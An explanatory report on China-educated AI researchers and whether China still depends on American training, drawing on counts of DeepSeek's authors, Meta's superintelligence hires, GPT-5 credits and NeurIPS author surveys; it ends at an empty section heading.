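# China-educated researchers in US AI labs and China's reliance on American training

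## The claim that China no longer needs American training

For decades, students from China who wanted to do leading research in artificial intelligence usually took a first degree at a Chinese university, then a doctorate at an American one, then a job in an American laboratory. Some later went home. China has drawn heavily on returnees, known in Chinese as "sea turtles" (a pun on the word for coming back from overseas), since its economic reforms of the late 1970s. The arrangement gave American laboratories able staff and China people with American experience. Since early 2025, a number of writers have argued that China no longer needs it.

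People who make this claim rely largely on one company, DeepSeek. It is based in Hangzhou and builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which anyone can download. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in July 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, and outsiders began to ask who had built it. Liang had already told an interviewer that nobody behind V2, a DeepSeek model from 2024, had come back from overseas. Times Higher Education, in *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, translated his next words as "they are all local".

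Ryan Allen, who studies higher education at Soka University of America, drew the general conclusion that China no longer needs American training. His *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (2025) described DeepSeek's team as Chinese graduates "who do not need the United States". A photo caption in Liu's *The returnees* (2026), an article in Singapore's *Business Times*, makes a more limited claim, that DeepSeek's rise proves elite Chinese researchers do not have to work for American companies. People often conflate this claim about where researchers work with Allen's claim about where they learn.

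Allen's version, which this report calls the self-sufficiency claim, is that China can staff leading AI laboratories without people trained in the United States. Testing it requires distinguishing a few groups. A China-educated researcher took an undergraduate degree at a university in China. Surveys use that degree as a rough stand-in for origin, though it does not establish citizenship. A US-trained researcher took a graduate degree, or did substantial research work, at a US university or company. Many people are both China-educated and US-trained. A returnee is a China-educated researcher who studied or worked abroad and then moved back to China. A frontier lab is a company team, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose models.

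It also matters whether a figure describes a stock, the number of people in a place at one date, or a flow, the number who move in a given period. Suppose American labs employ 1,000 China-educated researchers, and in one year 50 leave for China while 60 arrive. A newspaper could truthfully report a wave of departures even though the stock had grown.

### Two counts of DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek publishes no staff list, but its papers name the people who worked on each model. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) starts from the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Amy Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and Emerson Johnston was then a master's student at Stanford. In February 2025, they looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of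 research publications that sorts papers into author profiles and records the institutions each author gave on each paper. They put each person's institutions in order of year and treated the sequence as that person's career history. The method's great strength is that it covers nearly the whole team, including obscure members.

OpenAlex lists affiliations for 201 of the 223 researchers. Of these, 111 had never had an affiliation outside China. Forty-nine had listed a US institution at some point, 31 of them in only one year. Nine had US affiliations spanning five years or more, and three of them still had a US affiliation. In 2025, 171 of the 201 were at Chinese institutions.

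In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. The pool grew by more than half, but the main proportion barely changed.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
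| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Signed every paper, only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 with data | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart see two separate problems for the United States in these figures. American institutions train researchers who then leave, and China produces frontier researchers who never come. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and those who stayed longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there. In a follow-up policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Stanford HAI, 2025), Johnston and Zegart urge Washington to compete harder for such researchers.

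Some of their figures weaken the self-sufficiency claim, however. They call the 31 people who signed every paper the Key Team. In the 2026 update, only 10 of the 31 had purely Chinese careers, a much lower share than in the whole pool. The other 21 were not necessarily US-trained. In the 2025 data, 14 Key Team members had been abroad. Eight of those had a US affiliation, and the rest had links to countries such as Britain, Australia, Canada and South Korea. Still, foreign experience appears more common among the company's core researchers than among the others.

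The V3 paper's full list of 197 authors also includes 30 people who annotated data and 17 who worked in business and compliance. They did no research and would not be expected to have American doctorates. Some will have dropped out of the count because they had no publications, but any who stayed in probably raise the share of purely Chinese careers. The Key Team is a better test because nearly all of its members worked in research and engineering.

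In the first study, the 49 authors with US affiliations averaged 2,168 citations, against 1,059 for all authors. In the second, the 80 authors with US affiliations averaged 4,108 and were the most accomplished group in the pool. If the affiliations were sound, these figures would be a good argument that DeepSeek's strongest researchers are disproportionately those with American experience, and that the company may owe more to the United States than a head count suggests.

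### Merged names and missing visits

Many of these US affiliations look wrong. Zegart and Johnston list the 65 US institutions that OpenAlex links to 49 DeepSeek authors. The list includes Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer, FuelCell Energy, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. One or two of these may be real, since people do change fields, but as a group they are odd affiliations for people who build language models.

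The easiest case to check is Liang himself, whom Zegart and Johnston place among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. His known biography includes no time in the United States. He earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University, finishing in 2010, tried out uses of AI in Chengdu, and from 2013 founded several investment firms in China. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex had credited him with papers by one or more other people named Wenfeng Liang.

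The 2025 study appears to have confused Zhenda Xie, another member of the Key Team, with a physicist of the same name. It lists Xie as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Optica, a society for optics researchers, and counts him among the nine long-stay authors. But the DeepSeek researcher's own page, *Zhenda Xie 解振达*, lists an engineering degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2018, a doctorate from Tsinghua University in 2023, and no American post. *Harnessing high-dimensional hyperentanglement through a biphoton frequency comb* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on entangled photons and lists the physicist, its first author, at UCLA and Columbia University. DeepSeek's Xie was an undergraduate in China at the time.

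Other members of the Key Team raise milder doubts:

- Daya Guo appears in the study with posts at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York and at Microsoft Research in Britain. A profile by Tech Buzz China (2026) has him taking a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University, with joint supervision from Microsoft Research Asia. OpenAlex may have matched the right company to the wrong country.
- Zhihong Shao appears with a link to the University of Michigan. His career path in Tech Buzz China's *SHAO Zhihong (邵智宏)* (2026) runs from Beihang University to a Tsinghua doctorate. A research visit could explain the difference, and so could a namesake.
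- Junxiao Song appears with a link to South Korea. *Junxiao Song*, a short biography on his doctoral supervisor's website, lists a first degree from Zhejiang and a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.
- Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang appear among seven authors who went to the United States and stayed. Both signed all five of DeepSeek's papers, which would be an unusual record for people who had settled in America.

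The table's two figures for the Key Team, 14 of 28 and 10 of 31, support the same conclusion. The first five papers were all signed by 31 people, and so were all seven. Anyone who signed all seven must have signed the first five, so the two Key Teams should be the same 31 people. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10 in about a year. A few of them may have gained a foreign affiliation in that time, or Johnston and Zegart may have changed a rule, but a change in the database seems at least as likely.

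OpenAlex lists two known failures in its documentation. Splitting spreads one person's work across several profiles, and merging puts several people's work in one. In October 2024 Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, told users that an import of outside author records had introduced new errors, with a fix due in January. Zegart and Johnston drew their data in November, before the fix was due. In May 2026 Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, complained to OpenAlex's user group that the profile of Miaosen Pang, an author on a metals paper, seemed to contain a biomedical researcher's work as well. OpenAlex matches institutions more accurately than authors, but its accuracy varies. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* puts precision above 98% for most academic institutions and warns of worse results for companies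 and small institutes, which often have short names made of common words.

Chinese names are especially hard for such systems. *Effect of Chinese characters on machine learning for Chinese author name disambiguation* attributes this to how many people share both surname and forename. Spelling names in Roman letters makes the problem worse, because many different characters end up with the same spelling. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tried to measure the resulting errors. They established which papers had really been written by each of 900 scholars in China who had published in highly ranked journals, then compared those lists with the databases. In OpenAlex, 87 of the 900 had more than one profile and 72 had none. Zhao and Chen call OpenAlex's precision "not high" in any region, and mention a profile for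 "zhang, zhiguo" that seems to combine three people.

Those two counts measure splitting and omission, which would hide American ties. Merging several people under one identifier can create false ties. Zhao and Chen's clearest count of merging comes from a rival database, Clarivate, where 40 identifiers in the Chinese sample each covered several people, compared with five in the American sample. Nobody appears to have measured the rate of merging for DeepSeek's authors, so the size of the error in the two Hoover studies is a matter of judgement.

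The direction of the error is easier to reason about, though this is an inference and not a finding of Zegart and Johnston. Merging profiles overstates US ties. If OpenAlex merges a DeepSeek engineer with a namesake in Ohio, the engineer appears to have spent time in the US and is no longer counted among those with purely Chinese careers. Study abroad that led to no publications has the opposite effect. Someone who took a taught master's degree in California and never wrote a paper there would look as if he had never left China. Splitting one person's papers between two profiles also understates US ties when the American papers are in the profile that Zegart and Johnston did not pick.

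Merged profiles also undermine the argument from citations. A merged profile combines the papers of two or more people, so it gains both foreign addresses and citations. This would make authors with US affiliations look more eminent than their colleagues even if American experience made no difference. Xie's eight American years put Xie in the group of nine long-stay authors who averaged 4,541 citations. US ties and eminence may still be linked, but these figures cannot establish that.

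Allen's essay offers a check that does not depend on OpenAlex. He looked up 31 DeepSeek researchers by hand, using personal pages, LinkedIn and similar sources. He chose the people whom the papers call core contributors and those marked as having left, so his group differs from the Key Team. He found where 22 of them had studied. Every core contributor to R1 whom he could trace had earned all their degrees in China. Two people who had worked on DeepSeek's image models had foreign doctorates, Xingchao Liu from the University of Texas at Austin and Zizheng Pan from Monash University in Australia. Pan had also been an intern at the American chipmaker Nvidia. Another researcher had been a visiting student at Stanford, which Allen did not count because it brought no degree. The other nine remain untraced, and people choose what to put in an online biography. Even so, the 22 checked biographies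 are better evidence of who trained these researchers than the 201 careers assembled from OpenAlex, which wrongly places Liang in America.

Allen also traced 13 of the team's academic advisers and found that eight had taken all their degrees in China. Three had American doctorates, including Baining Guo of Microsoft, who earned his at Cornell University and supervised Xie at Tsinghua. Xie spent his doctoral years as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and Daya Guo trained there too. Their cases complicate the definition of a US-trained researcher, because Microsoft is a US company but, as Allen points out, an intern at its Asian laboratory need never set foot in the United States. Both men trained partly at an American institution, though neither fits the usual career path.

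### Three questions in one claim

The self-sufficiency claim runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

The degree histories of DeepSeek's researchers are strong evidence that China can train at home a team capable of building a leading model, subject to the reservation about Microsoft. The doubtful entries in OpenAlex mostly strengthen the case, because the best-documented ones wrongly show home-trained researchers as having been abroad. But one team of a few hundred people is not enough to tell how many more such teams Chinese universities could fill.

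Even if China no longer needs American training, its labs may still draw on US-trained people. The evidence on whether they do is the careers of their founders and leaders, and the flow of returnees into the labs. DeepSeek may not be typical, because Liang set out to hire locally and the founders of some of its rivals trained in the United States.

DeepSeek's author lists are almost no help in judging whether China-educated researchers still choose the United States, because they leave out everyone who went to America and took a job there. Judging that requires the rosters of American teams, such as the one Meta assembled in 2025, and surveys of authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference. The surveys show how many China-educated researchers work in each country. Those numbers give a retention rate, the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who now work in China.

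## Who is on the teams of US frontier labs

Some of the Chinese graduates missing from DeepSeek's author lists work at American frontier labs. Two lists of Meta staff from mid-2025 give a partial view of them. One is a memo from Meta's chief executive naming 11 recruits, and the other is an anonymous leak about a team of 44. People often confuse the two, but only the memo came from Meta's management.

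### The eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo

On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that he was gathering the company's work on large AI models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. His memo, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, introduced 11 researchers who had joined that day or in the previous few weeks. It describes what each had built but does not give anyone's birthplace, citizenship or degree.

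*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, a New York Times article by Metz and Tan, reports that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. It attributes the number to a memo the newspaper had seen. The text in Fortune has no birthplaces, so the Times may have seen a different document.

Metz and Tan do not name the seven. However, seven of the 11 have Chinese names. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), also counts seven *huaren*, a word for ethnic Chinese people of any nationality. The table is based on the assumption that these are the same seven people. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

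| Recruit | First degree | Doctorate | In the US by | Hired from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuchao Bi | Zhejiang University | University of California, Berkeley | 2007 | OpenAI |
| Huiwen Chang | — | — | — | OpenAI |
| Ji Lin | — | — | — | OpenAI |
| Hongyu Ren | — | — | — | OpenAI |
| Pei Sun | — | — | — | Google DeepMind |
| Jiahui Yu | University of Science and Technology of China | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | before 2022 | OpenAI |
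| Shengjia Zhao | Tsinghua University | Stanford University | about 2016 | OpenAI |

The three complete rows are not equally well sourced. The source for Zhao's degrees is NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that relied on his LinkedIn profile. He finished at Tsinghua in 2016, and his row is based on the assumption that he went straight on to Stanford. The source for Yu's degrees is the Phoenix article, which does not date them, but he had finished his doctorate and was working at Google by 2022. The source for Bi's degrees is the weakest of the three, IQ.wiki's online encyclopedia entry *Shuchao Bi*. According to the entry, he taught undergraduates at Berkeley from 2007.

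All three followed the old pattern of earning a first degree in China and a doctorate in the United States, so the Times's phrase "educated in other countries" describes only part of their education. The four whose degrees are unconfirmed count as US-trained because they did research at American companies. Chang, for example, had designed image generators at Google Research before joining OpenAI, and Sun had built perception systems for the self-driving car company Waymo.

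None of the seven China-born recruits came to Meta from China. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reports that seven of the 11 recruits came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the start-up Sesame. Combined with the memo, this means that six of the seven recruits from OpenAI were born in China. Zuckerberg was moving researchers between American companies, so the number in the country did not change.

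Zhao soon became the most senior scientist among them when Zuckerberg made him chief scientist of the new group in July 2025 (Wagner 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). Zhao, who has a degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Stanford, had worked on the original ChatGPT. OpenAI had also listed him among more than 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, its first reasoning model, against which people measured DeepSeek's R1.

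By late 2026 at least one of the seven had left. Yu announced in August that he was leaving Meta to found a company, without saying what it would do. 凤凰网 lists other departures from Meta's AI teams but none of the other six, which is weak evidence that they were still there in August. The article also mentions Ruoming Pang, formerly head of Apple's foundation models team, and Pengchuan Zhang, a mathematics graduate of Tsinghua. Neither was in Zuckerberg's memo, and both went to OpenAI. Chinese researchers reported to be leaving Meta may therefore be moving within the American industry.

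### The leaked list of 44

On 19 July 2025, X user Deedy (@deedydas) posted what he described as a detailed list of all 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team. He said it came from an anonymous Meta employee, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. According to his summary, 50% of the team were "from China", 75% were first-generation immigrants, 75% had doctorates and 70% were researchers. He listed 40% as having come from OpenAI, 20% from Google DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just bought a large stake.

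Meta has not confirmed the list. The percentages look plausible beside the memo, where an even higher share, seven of 11 people, were born in China. If all 11 are among the 44, about 15 of the other 33 were "from China", or 45%.

The meaning of "from China" is harder to settle. Deedy could have meant people born in China, people with Chinese first degrees, or Chinese citizens. If whoever compiled the spreadsheet went by surnames, the half might include people from Singapore or the United States. Neowin's article begins with "from China", then uses "Chinese or Chinese-origin researchers", and ends with a warning about how Washington might react to a team that is half "Chinese nationals". Nothing in the post supports calling them Chinese nationals. A researcher who left Beijing for graduate school in 2007 may well have been an American citizen for years.

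The 44 people on the leaked list were also a small part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included the teams working on Llama and Meta's AI products, the older research laboratory FAIR, and a new group developing the next generation of models. The list probably describes that new group. A chart from The Information, last updated in January 2026, shows more than 60 of the division's leaders and researchers, nearly 30 of whom report directly to its head, Alexandr Wang. The chart doesn't show where they came from.

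### Fifteen per cent or fifty

The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and found that 15% of them held a Chinese degree. That is much lower than the figure for the Meta team, half of which was Chinese, but both figures can be right.

The main reason is that the lists include different kinds of staff. OpenAI's credits for GPT-5 include people in marketing and design, jobs for which American companies have little reason to recruit from Chinese computer science departments. Meta's 44 were mostly researchers with doctorates, and Meta had hired many of them as stars from rival labs. Fifteen per cent of OpenAI's 483 is about 72 people, more than three times the 22 that Deedy's post implies for Meta. If 200 of the 483 did research, a number invented for illustration, and all 72 were among them, the Chinese-educated share of OpenAI's researchers would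 be 36%.

The two counts also use different criteria. The Economist looked for a degree from China, which would exclude a person who was born in Shanghai and went to college in Michigan. A leaked spreadsheet could easily count the same person as "from China".

Neither number is a good estimate for American frontier labs. The leaked list exaggerates the share because it covers a small group of expensive hires, and the GPT-5 credits lower it by including people who do no research. Comparable counts from 2026 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI would help a great deal but are hard to find.

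Metz and Tan add some evidence that the star hires were not an exception. Three people familiar with Meta's AI teams told them of a standing joke that new staff need two languages, Hack (Meta's in-house programming language) and Mandarin. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the teams before Zuckerberg's recruitment drive.

### What a roster can show

The argument from these lists against the self-sufficiency claim is roughly that American labs employ many people who earned their first degrees in China, went to the United States for their doctorates and stayed to work. The conclusion is that talent is still flowing from China to America and that China still depends on American training.

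A team roster does not show whether Chinese students still choose American universities, because most of the people on it arrived long before it was drawn up. Bi was at Berkeley by 2007, and Zhao probably reached Stanford nine years before Zuckerberg's memo. DeepSeek did not exist when they chose to study in the US. The memo would have listed the same 11 names even if every Chinese student had stopped applying to American universities in 2023.

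Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* covers 10,969 Chinese-affiliated researchers who published at one of three leading machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, and groups them by the year they appear to have finished their doctorates. The 2015 cohort has 164 people and the 2025 cohort has 1,480. In the 2025 cohort, 596 people trained in China. The rest, a majority, have no recorded Chinese doctorate, but the Atlas does not show how many of them trained in the United States.

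The Atlas also suggests that researchers who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years later. If that delay runs from the doctorate, someone like Zhao, who went from Stanford to OpenAI in 2022, would be unlikely to return before 2029. A 2025 roster therefore includes many people who have not yet reached the point at which earlier cohorts returned.

The lists are better evidence about the United States. Whatever the exact share, a significant part of the research staff at two leading American labs learned their mathematics and programming at Chinese universities, and American taxpayers and universities did not pay for that education. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the last days of the Biden administration, found that China produces more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers are growing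 faster. In the United States, noncitizens earn nearly half of the doctorates in those subjects.

If American labs lost their Chinese graduates, they would hire other people, so the harm would depend on how good the replacements were. Meta's pay offers suggest that people who had worked at a frontier lab were scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that only a few leadership posts could attract such a sum, and only as a whole package. Even by Stone's account, the pay was extraordinary. But Meta was paying for experience of building models at OpenAI and Google, so its offers are little evidence of whether graduates of Chinese universities in particular would be hard to replace.

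The lists show much less about China's own need for US-trained researchers. A Chinese researcher with a Stanford doctorate who works at Meta doesn't help a lab in Hangzhou unless they return to China or teach people who do. US labs can employ many US-trained Chinese researchers while Chinese labs manage without them.

The best reply to this is that the researchers' choices are evidence. Graduates of Tsinghua or the University of Science and Technology of China could have had their pick of Chinese doctoral programmes. They moved to America instead, despite the sacrifices involved, and most have not gone back. (The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025; the next section examines that figure.) Presumably America offered them something that China did not, and Yu's career suggests what it might have been.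 At Illinois he studied under Thomas Huang, a pioneer of computer vision, and he was an intern at Nvidia, Google Brain and the American arm of the Chinese search company Baidu. He then helped to lead work on Google's Gemini and on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

This is a good argument about the period when people like Yu made their choices, but it is weaker for the present, for three reasons. People may choose an American doctorate because it leads to an American job, with American pay and computing power, even if they could learn as much at home. The lists also leave out equally able classmates who stayed in China, so they cannot show that those who left became better researchers. And people can prefer American training without needing it, as Allen's findings about the R1 team suggest.

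A direct comparison of US-trained and home-trained researchers of similar ability would be stronger evidence than the rosters. Johnston and Zegart's citation figures come closest to such a comparison, but OpenAlex's merged profiles make them unreliable. For now, the rosters support the view that American labs have depended on Chinese universities and that the best Chinese graduates of the 2000s and 2010s found America more attractive, but they do not refute the self-sufficiency claim.

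### What American labs would lose, and the fear of espionage

If American labs depend on these researchers, policies that drive them away hurt those labs. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment who worked on its study of the 100 researchers, told Metz and Tan that "the US AI industry is the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent". Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a wider crackdown on Chinese researchers as a threat to American companies' edge in AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also cites studies showing that, in leading AI papers, authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as authors from the United States.

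*Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) is a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy. Simon lists graduate labour, postdoctoral researchers and the volume of laboratory work among the things the United States would have to replace, and finds little sign that the country is investing on the scale required.

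But many people in Silicon Valley worry that Chinese employees could pass American companies' secrets to the Chinese government, according to Metz and Tan, who call the worry "not unfounded". Their example is a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of how its technology worked. This is a poor example because Metz and Tan do not connect the hacker with China or with anyone on OpenAI's staff, and a company with no Chinese researchers could suffer the same break-in.

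There are still grounds for the worry. A single person with access to a frontier lab's methods could give away work that cost a great deal to develop, and Chinese citizens with family in China may face pressure that their colleagues do not. Sheehan accepts that the risk exists but thinks the benefits of hiring and collaborating with Chinese researchers far outweigh it. Neither he nor his opponents have quantified the benefits or the risk, and he is comparing a steady, visible benefit with a rare loss that companies have reason to keep quiet.

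His position is stronger against broad exclusion than against security measures inside the labs. Limits on who can see a model's code and training methods apply to insiders of every nationality. Excluding Chinese researchers would deprive American labs of the people on Zuckerberg's list, and some of them would take what they know to competitors in China.

Suspicion can also drive staff away from a company without any change in the law. In 2025 the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google and wrote that one reason was the "anti-China statements" of Anthropic's leaders. Google is also an American company, so the United States did not lose a researcher.

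## What surveys of conference authors show

Surveys of conference authors cover many institutions, while a roster describes one team on one date. The best-known survey covers NeurIPS in 2019, 2022 and 2025, so its results can show change over time. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives.

MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025, devised the method. Its staff drew a random sample of authors with accepted papers, looked up each person's career, and recorded the countries of their first degree, graduate school and current workplace. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, would count as Chinese by origin because of his first degree, and American by graduate school and workplace. In an earlier study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) used the location of an author's high school where it could find one, and called both measures of origin imperfect.

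The 2019 round covered 675 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that China had educated 29% of them, more than the United States (20%) or Europe (17%). But only 11% of all authors worked in China, while 59% worked in the United States. Of the China-educated authors, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

The next round, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), found that the China-educated share had risen to 47%. People with first degrees from the United States or China made up 75% of the authors at US institutions, up from 58%. The United States was still by far the most common workplace for the authors MacroPolo ranked in the top 2%.

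### Most of those already in America stayed

Each round draws a new sample, so the surveys compare populations and do not follow individuals. Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the 2019 round, and Sophie Zhuang later tracked the 100 China-educated researchers in that round's sample who were at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

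The sample is only 100 people, so by the usual calculation the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Even 79% would rule out a mass return among people of this kind. But the study leaves out everyone who arrived after 2019 and everyone who might once have come but chose not to. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States has kept its Chinese researchers but lost some of its ability to attract new ones, though they call the evidence for the second point limited.

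Doctoral stay rates, which measure the share of foreign doctoral graduates who still live in the United States some years later, provide a check on a much larger group. Sheehan and Zhuang put the historical long-term rate for Chinese graduates at around 90%. For AI, a study by Remco Zwetsloot and co-authors at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that 80% of international graduates of all nationalities stayed, according to Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019).

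The newest official US figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) and cover all of science and engineering. *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) shows that 13,150 of the 15,800 Chinese graduates of 2017–19, or 83%, still lived in the United States in 2023. The five-year stay rate was 88% in the previous NCSES round, so it may have fallen. But *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), also from NCSES, shows that the ten-year rate for Chinese graduates rose from 81% to 85% over the same two rounds. Some of this is probably noise, since the ten-year rate for all nationalities in computer and mathematical sciences jumped from 63% to 76% between two cohorts that overlap by a year.

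Graduates' plans have also changed little. In 2018, 79.4% of new Chinese doctorate recipients intended to stay in the United States, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. The share fell to 73.8% in 2021 and recovered to 79.3% in 2024. The number of Chinese graduates grew slightly between 2018 and 2024, from 6,188 to 6,756.

In the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026), Zegart and Johnston warn that America's advantages over China in science and engineering talent are narrowing rapidly. Official stay rates up to 2023 give little sign that this is because Chinese graduates of American universities are leaving. But those rates don't include Chinese students who never enrol in America.

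### The 2025 round

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang ran the third round of the survey, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026 as *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of these authors from first degree to current workplace. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the career data came from histories that researchers write themselves on OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for submissions. Ma and Yang used AI tools to help process these histories, and people checked the results.

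Career histories that people write themselves are largely free of an error that made many of the DeepSeek records in OpenAlex unreliable, the merging of different people with the same name. But Ma and Yang could trace only the 40% of authors with full histories, who may not be typical of the rest.

The table compares the three rounds. The 2019 shares come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and most of the later ones from Ma and Yang. In the last row, the 38% comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and the 42% is calculated by adding to it the rise of four percentage points that Ma and Yang report.

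| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| China-educated, as a share of all authors | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| China's retention rate | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| China-educated, as a share of US-based authors | 27% | 38% | 42% |

China overtook the United States as a workplace between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese researchers stay because China's AI industry has more jobs for them and tighter visa rules make it harder to go to the United States. The retention rate counts both people who never left and people who returned, since both work in China. "Working" seems to include studying for a doctorate, so some of those counted as retained may still leave.

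The table gives the US share for 2022 as 46%, but Sheehan and Zhuang give 42%. The lower figure might be a copying error, because MacroPolo also uses 42% for the share of authors working outside their home country. However, two other figures for 2022 also differ, each by one point. The China-educated share is 47% in MacroPolo's account and 46% in Ma and Yang's, and the share working in China is 28% in Sheehan and Zhuang's account and 27% in Ma and Yang's. It seems more likely that Ma and Yang recalculated the old data under slightly different rules, perhaps leaving out people with incomplete careers, though the reason is still unclear. If the 2022 figure is 42%, the US share fell by eight points instead of 12, but China leads in 2025 with either figure.

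In *China is winning the AI talent race*, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 random papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that papers with lead authors based in China outnumbered those from America or from Europe for the first time. Of all the authors, 51% had started out in China and 12% in America. Nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors, against 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American university.

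The gap between The Economist's 51% and Ma and Yang's 57% is probably too wide to be due to chance. One possible cause is that The Economist sampled papers while Ma and Yang counted people, so an author with five papers had five chances to enter The Economist's sample. Another is that China-educated authors may be more likely to complete their OpenReview profiles. The two surveys agree on retention. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports The Economist's figure as nearly 70%.

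City AM reports that around three-fifths of the China-educated authors had continued their studies in China, so most had both their first degree and their graduate training there. DeepSeek's home-trained team is therefore much less unusual than it looked in early 2025. If this share and the share working in China both refer to all China-educated authors, at least one in ten works in China without having done graduate study there. That group should include returnees and people with no graduate degree.

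### More at home and more abroad

A rising retention rate does not mean that fewer Chinese researchers are available to other countries, because the total number of Chinese researchers has grown so fast.

According to the table, 46% of authors in 2022 were China-educated and 43% of those worked outside China, so China-educated researchers working outside China made up about 20% of all authors. In 2025 the figures were 57% and 31%, which puts the group at about 18%. Its share fell only slightly while the number of accepted papers more than doubled.

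Suppose the 2022 conference had 1,000 authors, and the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers. In 2022, 460 authors would have been China-educated, with 262 working in China and 198 abroad. By 2025, about 2,180 authors would have included 1,243 educated in China, with 857 working there and 385 abroad. The number abroad would have nearly doubled even though the share working in China rose by 12 points. About three in four of the additional China-educated authors would have worked in China.

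The exact growth depends on which papers one counts. KrASIA counts 5,290 accepted papers for 2025. Ma and Yang count more, probably because they include some of the conference's smaller tracks. By KrASIA's count, the total slightly less than doubled and the number abroad would be about 350, which doesn't change the conclusion.

For every 1,000 conference authors, the calculation puts about 176 China-educated people in the United States in 2022 and about 313 in 2025. Their share of the American workforce rose from 38% to 42%, even though the proportion of all China-educated authors who chose the United States fell from about 38% to about 25%. Their number in the United States grew because there were many more China-educated authors overall, and their share of the workforce rose because US-educated authors had become scarcer at the conference.

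About 96% of the authors working in China took their first degree there (69% of 57%, divided by 41%), compared with about 34% for the United States (the same calculation, using Ma and Yang's retention rate of 89%). So by 2025, US institutions had more NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees than with American ones. This is stronger evidence than the Meta list that American AI research depends on Chinese undergraduate education, because it covers thousands of people who were not selected for their fame.

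### The 30-to-1 ratio and the net gain of 2,145

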